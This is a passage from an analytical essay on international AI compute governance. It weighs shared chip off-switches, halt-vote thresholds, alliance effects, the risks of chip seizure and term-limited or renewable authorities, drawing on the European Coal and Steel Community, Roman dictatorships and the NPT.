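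A state can therefore leave MAIM without notice by moving its data centres into mountains and securing its networks. Every state would then still have its own chips, and the leading state would still be ahead. States without cyberweapons or missiles would have had no protection even before that. Each state with such weapons also decides alone when to use them, so a single government that misreads the evidence could start a conflict.

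### An off-switch that several states share

The Multi-Sovereign AI Deterrence Strategy, a 2026 proposal, combines MAIM with an authority called the International Organization Controlling Compute Resources. The organization would gather most of the world's frontier computing power into a few secure sites and develop AI there. It could punish violations by reducing a state's access to the organization's models and, in the worst cases, to any computing power.

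Member states would hold two further means of enforcement, which they could use against the organisation itself as well as against a defector. First, members could jointly turn off chips remotely. The strategy suggests that about 30 per cent of members should be enough to do this, but allows for a higher threshold. Second, as a last resort, a single state could attack a site with missiles. The organisation would build its sites in remote places so that an attack would kill few people.

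With the off-switch, removal depends much less on strength. In the earlier example, where four states have 75, 15, 5 and 5 units of power, no group of states could remove an effective authority without the strongest one. If each state had one vote, the two smallest could stop the authority's chips, because two of four members exceed the 30 per cent threshold.

#### How many votes a halt should need

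If the organisation has ten members with equal votes and any three can order a halt, eight would have to collude to shield a forbidden project. Lowering the threshold makes such collusion harder, but it also makes it easier to halt a legitimate project.

The table shows both effects. It assumes that each member has a 5 per cent chance of misusing its vote in a given year, independently of the others. The last column assumes that one member is racing and will not vote to stop itself, and that each of the other nine has a 60 per cent chance of voting for a halt.

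| Votes needed for a halt | Members needed to shield a project | Chance of a halt through misuse | Chance of halting a real violator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 40% | Over 99.9% |
| 3 | 8 | 1.2% | 97% |
| 6 | 5 | Under 0.001% | 48% |
| 10 | 1 | Practically none | None |

If one vote is enough to cause a halt, as in MAIM, misuse causes one in two years out of five. If all ten members must agree, each has a veto. Baruch wanted to abolish the veto because it would let a violator protect itself. Requiring three votes largely avoids both dangers, though the chance of at least one wrongful halt over ten years would still be about 11 per cent.

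The threshold of three also meets the deterrence condition in the earlier main example. If detection and effective action each have a 0.95 chance of success, the overall chance of stopping a violator is about 0.88, above the 0.80 needed for deterrence. With a threshold of six, the overall chance would be about 0.44.

#### What blocs do to these numbers

States do not vote independently. If three of the ten belong to an alliance that always votes together, one bad decision by that alliance is enough to cause a halt, and the yearly chance of misuse rises from 1.2 to about 5.4 per cent. If the ten split into two alliances of five, it rises to almost 10 per cent. Each alliance could then switch off the other's data centres, and the other could not prevent it.

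Alliances also make it easier to protect a violator. If a racing state had seven loyal allies, the other two members could not stop it. Hamilton expected a defaulting American state to win over its neighbours, and a state that can offer trade, weapons or AI services might do the same.

Equal votes are hard to obtain as well, because the United States would have to let any three small countries switch off most of its AI industry. The United States and China would probably ask for votes in proportion to their computing power instead. By Miailhe's figures, the United States would then have 75 per cent of the votes and could order a halt alone. All the other countries together would have 25 per cent, less than the 30 per cent needed to halt an American project.

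A racing state would also have to offer little to get a halt, since it would need only two partners. Countries that use little AI would lose the least from a halt, so they might trade their votes for little in return.

#### The last resort

A missile strike needs no vote, so it brings back the problem of states acting alone. If four members could each launch one, and each had a 1 per cent yearly chance of doing so wrongly, the chance of at least one wrongful strike would be about 4 per cent a year, more than three times the risk of a wrongful halt by vote. A government would presumably be more careful with missiles than with a vote, but a mistake would also do far more harm.

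The location of the sites then matters. Rendall and colleagues' doubts about striking a nuclear-armed rival apply fully if the organisation's main site is in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. A threat to strike a country without nuclear weapons would be more credible, but that country would have to agree to become a target. Concentrating chips in a few sites also gives each host far more to seize than it would have had under the 1946 plan. The strategy relies on the off-switch to make a seizure pointless, whereas the 1946 committee relied on plants in other countries.

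### When a minority disables the enforcement

A minority of states that can halt the authority may do so in order to race. Suppose a state has hidden some chips and wants time to use them. It accuses the authority of abuse, persuades two partners to vote with it, and switches off the authority's computers. Officials can no longer use AI to search for secret projects or defend their networks. They also can no longer threaten to cut off members' computing power, because it is already off.

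The state's gain depends on what happens to the organisation's chips. In the table, the organisation has a million H100s, half of them in the racing state's territory, and the state has hidden another 20,000.

| What happens to the organisation's chips | Working chips in the racing state | Working chips elsewhere | Racing state's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The organisation keeps running them | 20,000 | 500,000, plus 500,000 on its soil under the organisation's control | 2% |
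| Each host takes those on its soil | 520,000 | 500,000 | 51% |
| The same, but with the chips spread evenly among ten hosts | 120,000 | 900,000 | 12% |
| They all stop working | 20,000 | 0 | 100% |

If removing the authority releases the chips to the states that host them, the racing state gets 26 times as many chips as it had hidden. It can start a large project that day, and its rivals will probably start their own. Spreading the chips evenly among the ten hosts takes away its lead, as the 1946 committee intended, but all ten can still race.

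If chips need licences to run, a long halt in licensing could help a racing state. The state would gain no new chips, but its small hidden stock would be the only one still working. At the optimistic speed used for the MIRI limits, 20,000 H100s could perform about 5 × 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, roughly 50 times the MIRI ceiling for a training run.

Several rules would reduce this advantage. The minority could have the power to stop chips but never to release them. It could be limited to halting one site at a time, so that a complaint about one data centre would not shut down the others. Inspectors and the officials who track chips could work under a separate body and use computers that the off-switch does not affect. That way, members could still test an accuser's motives by asking it to accept inspections during the halt.

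Members would also need a rule for restarting the chips. If a restart required eight of ten votes, any three members could keep the chips off indefinitely and demand payment for their votes. If it required six, a majority could restore the chips within days of a false accusation, but it could also restore them to an authority that really was abusing the other four members. A minority could then stop the authority only until six members wanted it to continue.

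All of this assumes that chips stay off while a hostile government holds them. The hardware for this isn't ready, and a host with months to tamper with half a million chips might eventually get many of them working. The strategy also mentions installing devices that destroy the chips, which would prevent this. But a wrongful vote would then destroy the chips and any services that relied on them, and a million H100s cost about $31 billion at 2025 prices.

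Governments would disagree about which outcome they wanted. A government that mainly fears superintelligence should prefer chips that stop working, since this leaves the least computing power in use. One that mainly fears a rival might prefer an even release, so that nobody could get far ahead with a hidden stock. A leading state that hosts most of the data centres would do best if each host kept its chips, while its rival would want those chips destroyed. Similarly, in 1946 the United States wanted to keep its atomic bombs until international controls were working, while the Soviet Union wanted them destroyed first.

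## Designs that limit an authority's term and mandate

States can also keep control of an authority by giving it real power for only a limited time or purpose. The table lists five ways to do this, which negotiators can combine.

| Limit | What ends | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed term | The whole agreement, on a date set in advance | Nothing, unless members sign a new agreement |
| Renewal by vote | The agreement, if too few members vote for it | The agreement, if enough do |
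| Conditions for relaxing restrictions | Some or all of the limits on AI, once members accept that the conditions hold | The authority, which enforces any limits that remain |
| Narrow mandate | Nothing, but the authority never gains powers outside its field | Its powers inside that field |
| Dismissal of the executive | The officials' time in office | The institution, its rules and its powers |

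### A five-year agreement

Finke recommends that an agreement to limit training compute should end after five years. During that time, a new organisation would draft conditions for relaxing the limit. These conditions would have to cover AI systems that escape human control, catastrophic misuse and catastrophic effects on society. The parties would have to approve the conditions, because the organisation might make them too lax or too strict if it decided alone. If the parties could not agree after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or terminate it.

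The idea comes from the treaties that protect the ozone layer. The 1985 Vienna Convention committed states mainly to research, and the Montreal Protocol added binding limits two years later. Because AI advances much faster than the ozone layer thinned, Finke would impose the limit at once and postpone only the decision about what would justify lifting it.

He found no model for that decision in agreements on nuclear and biological weapons, warships, climate and ozone. None had criteria for ending the whole treaty. Some had end dates, but they mostly dealt with how a single state could leave.

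Finke judges possible conditions by four properties. An accurate condition is met when the risks have fallen, and not before, even if companies try to satisfy it on paper or opponents of AI try to keep the limit in place. A condition preserves sovereignty if a state that changes its mind about AI still has a plausible way out. It is verifiable if everyone can tell whether it has been met, and it has precedent if something similar has worked before. He ranks the properties in that order, assuming that governments fear AI about as much as they feared nuclear war in the 1960s. Less fearful governments would give more weight to the last three.

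| Condition | Accuracy | Sovereignty | Verifiability | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A date | Low | Medium | High | High |
| No AI-related incidents | Medium | Medium | High | Low |
| A global AI development project exists | Medium | Low | High | Low |
| Progress in safety research and preparation | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

A date is easy to check but is unrelated to the danger, so it does badly on the property Finke values most. His plan uses a date only until the parties have something better. The ratings are his own judgments, and his rating for incidents looks generous. He concedes that a quiet period under restrictions is weak evidence of what would happen without them, and that someone could deliberately cause incidents to keep the limit in force.

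The condition about a global project could make removal harder. Scher and colleagues also list such a project as a possible requirement for lifting the MIRI draft's limits, along with strong controls on misuse and a years-long record of solving problems in alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. Finke warns that the project could become powerful compared with any single state. Members would then have replaced a limited authority with one they might never be able to remove.

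Finke does not say what happens if the parties agree on neither extension nor termination, though his five-year limit suggests that the agreement would lapse. He also assumes that the parties cannot shut down each other's chips and that they comply mainly to protect their reputations. His plan therefore avoids the hardest part of the problem, because an end date matters more when an authority can make states obey.

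### Fifty years of shared coal and steel

France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg founded the European Coal and Steel Community after the Second World War to govern two industries that were essential for making weapons. The *Treaty establishing the European Coal and Steel Community* (1951) gave a nine-member High Authority the power to issue binding decisions, tax coal and steel production and fine companies. Its members served six-year terms and could not take instructions from any government.

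The High Authority was weaker against governments. If a state broke the treaty, the High Authority could withhold money it owed that state or let other members take countermeasures, but only with the support of two thirds of the Council, which had one minister from each government. The High Authority had no police, so national authorities enforced its fines. In 1959, when unsold coal was piling up, it asked the Council to approve production quotas, and the Council refused.

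Its mandate was narrow but could be extended. Adding a product to the treaty's lists of coal and steel required a unanimous Council. A unanimous Council could also approve decisions the treaty had not foreseen, if they were necessary for the treaty's aims. Members of an AI authority might use a similar clause to extend its powers from training to research, and each extension could look reasonable at the time.

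The parliamentary Assembly could dismiss the High Authority as a body by a two-thirds vote, which took 52 of its 78 members if everyone voted. France, West Germany and Italy had 18 seats each, so no country's delegates could force or block a dismissal alone, but the delegates of any two of these three could block one. The Assembly never used this power.

Dismissed officials would have carried on current business until governments replaced them, so the rules would have stayed in force throughout. This would be valuable in an AI authority, because a state that wanted to race would gain little by falsely accusing officials whose successors would enforce the same limit. But for the first six years, all six of the Community's governments had to agree on replacements, so any one of them could have kept dismissed officials in place. After that, five governments were enough, and the Community's court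 could annul a government's repeated vetoes if it found them abusive.

The Council's voting rule would be harder to copy. Most decisions needed the support of at least one state that produced a fifth or more of the Community's coal and steel, which in practice meant West Germany or France. By Miailhe's rough figures for compute, only the United States would reach that share, so it could block any such decision.

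The treaty expired on 23 July 2002, exactly 50 years after it took effect, and nobody tried to prevent it. The High Authority had already been gone for 35 years, so the expiry does not prove that a strong authority can end on schedule. In 1967, the members had merged it into what is now the European Commission, which also ran the European Economic Community (EEC). After the treaty expired, coal and steel came under the successor's general rules, and the remaining funds went to research on the two industries.

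Pescatore (2002), in *The ECSC Treaty, origin and model of European unification*, traces the foundations of the EEC's structure to the time-limited coal and steel treaty. Governments openly chose to give the EEC a much broader mandate and no end date. A time limit on a treaty may therefore not limit the powers it creates, since members can transfer those powers to a permanent body before the treaty expires.

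The same six states signed a treaty for a joint army in 1952, again for 50 years. Four of them ratified it, but the French parliament rejected it in 1954, partly out of fear of German rearmament. The 50-year limit was not enough to get France to share control of its soldiers.

### Roman dictators who resigned and two who did not need to

The Roman republic gave far more power to one man. In an emergency, one of the two consuls, the republic's highest elected officials, could appoint a dictator who outranked them both. Historians traditionally give the term as six months, but some recorded cases don't fit that limit. Custom probably constrained dictators more than the time limit did, since it required them to resign as soon as they had finished their task. They followed this custom for about three centuries, as far as the patchy early records show.

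A Roman dictator's assigned task also limited what he could do. In 363 BC, Lucius Manlius was appointed dictator to hammer a ritual nail into a temple wall, but he began to raise an army for a war he wanted to lead. His opponents forced him to resign and prosecuted him the next year.

Roman dictators had good reason to give up power. The consuls and the Senate stayed in office, and a dictator needed the Senate's permission to draw public money. His soldiers were mostly citizens who expected to return to their farms after the campaign.

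Rome stopped appointing dictators at the end of the third century BC. Lucius Cornelius Sulla revived the office 120 years later, after his army had won a civil war. The law that appointed him set no time limit and gave him the task of writing laws and reconstituting the state, which nobody else could declare complete. He had many of his opponents killed, yet he resigned voluntarily within about three years. Julius Caesar, who also came to power through civil war, held the office for 11 days in 49 BC and later for about a year. He then received a ten-year term and finally, weeks before his assassination, a term for life.

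By the time of Sulla and Caesar, Roman soldiers depended on their generals for pay and land, so they had more reason to obey them than the Senate. Earlier dictators had given up armies that the state had lent them, but Sulla and Caesar each had something close to a private army. An AI authority with its own force could likewise stay past the end of its term, and a vague mandate would give it an excuse to do so.

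### How an end date can weaken deterrence

An end date can also undermine an authority that intends to leave. Suppose two ambitious states sign a five-year agreement. With the values from the opening section, each gets 4 a year if both hold back, 5 if it races alone, 2 if both race and 0 if it holds back alone. The only penalty for racing is that the other state will race from the next year on.

1. In year five, no later year remains in which to retaliate. Each state does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race.
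2. In year four, each knows that the other will race next year anyway. The threat to retaliate is empty, so both race in year four too.
3. The same reasoning then applies to year three, year two and year one.

The agreement therefore collapses at the start, although both states would have been better off keeping it. Two cautious states could avoid this, because each prefers joint restraint even in the last year.

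The chance of renewal can also prevent the collapse. Suppose that each five-year term may lead to another, that states discount the future by 10 per cent a year, and that nobody renews after a violation. Racing early gains a state 1 once, while each later year of renewed restraint is worth 2 more to it than a year of racing. The two ambitious states can then keep to the agreement even in a term's final year if they see at least a 13 per cent chance of renewal. But the prospect of renewal will not restrain a state that expects one year of racing to bring lasting supremacy.

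An authority that relies on denial faces this problem only near the end of its term. In the earlier timing example, the authority needed nine months to detect a project, decide what to do and act. If its powers end after 60 months, it can stop only projects that begin in the first 51. In a two-year extension like Finke's, those nine months would be more than a third of the term. An authority that borrows force from its members might lose more than nine months, because members that plan to race soon have little reason to risk a war over a limit that is about to expire.

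States can also prepare without breaking any rule. Finke points out that developers who were confident the parties would not renew could spend the last months preparing, and that the limits might have to become stricter to prevent this. He also expects lobbying to concentrate on the renewal date. If better algorithms keep reducing the computation needed for a given ability by two thirds a year, then after five years a training run of a fixed size will achieve what would have taken 243 times as much computation at the start. The race could then resume much closer to superintelligence than it was when it stopped. Finke envisages raising the limit gradually so that everything doesn't become legal on a single day.

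### Powers that stop unless members renew them

A term that ends by declaration ends in practice only if officials obey the declaration. Members can avoid relying on that obedience if the authority needs something that only they can supply. The US Constitution, for example, forbids Congress from funding the army for more than two years at a time. From 1689, the English Parliament usually renewed the law on military discipline for only a year at a time, so a king who ruled without Parliament would have lost the legal means to punish deserters.

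Members could make an AI authority's budget and computers depend on regular renewal, like its treaty. If the authority's own chips needed a new licence from members every month, members could stop the chips from working as well as let the treaty expire. This would require licensing technology that is not ready yet, and it would not disarm any soldiers the authority had. Members would also have to stop the authority from building up savings that it could use after they cut its budget. Licences for members' own chips would have to be separate from the authority's renewal. Otherwise, states would have to renew the authority to keep their hospitals and banks running.

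The parties to a treaty can also agree to make a renewable term permanent. The NPT originally had a term of 25 years, after which its parties had to extend it either indefinitely or for one or more fixed periods. In 1995 they extended it indefinitely. States without nuclear weapons obtained new promises on disarmament in return, but they could no longer threaten to withhold renewal if the nuclear powers broke those promises.

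### Whether silence should end the authority

If members fail to decide, the authority must either lapse or continue. The table shows what four rules would mean for a ten-member authority.

| Rule | Members needed to end it | Members needed to keep it |
|---|---|---|
| It lapses unless all ten renew it | 1 | 10 |
| It lapses unless seven renew it | 4 | 7 |
| It continues unless seven end it | 7 | 4 |
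| It continues unless all ten end it | 10 | 1 |

Requiring all ten states to vote to renew the authority would be fragile even if they all meant well. If each independently had a 95 per cent chance of agreeing, all ten would agree only about 60 per cent of the time. A state that wanted to race could also block renewal by voting no.

The case for lapse by default is strongest when the authority has begun to abuse its power. Officials can bribe or threaten a few governments to block a vote against them, but winning active support from seven is harder. Under this rule, members too afraid to vote also count against the authority. Like an exit clause, the rule may also make hesitant governments more willing to join.

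Scher and colleagues prefer an agreement with no end date, which would last until AI development was no longer catastrophically dangerous. They think this could take decades. They accept that a five-year halt might reduce the risk substantially, but nobody knows how hard alignment is, so five years might be too short. Leaders can shorten a long halt if they later decide it is unnecessary, but no later vote could undo superintelligence if the halt lapsed during a dispute and someone built it.

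This argument is persuasive as long as members can still end the authority later. If the authority is gaining its own force, a mistaken renewal may be as permanent as a mistaken lapse. The safer default therefore depends on which power is up for renewal. The training limit and inspections could continue by default, because they do little to help officials resist removal. Any power to run advanced AI or raise troops could expire unless a large majority renewed it.

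That division would be hardest to maintain in a crisis. If inspectors found a secret project a month before the authority's emergency powers ran out, members would probably renew those powers. Officials who wanted to keep them would therefore have a reason to exaggerate the inspectors' findings.
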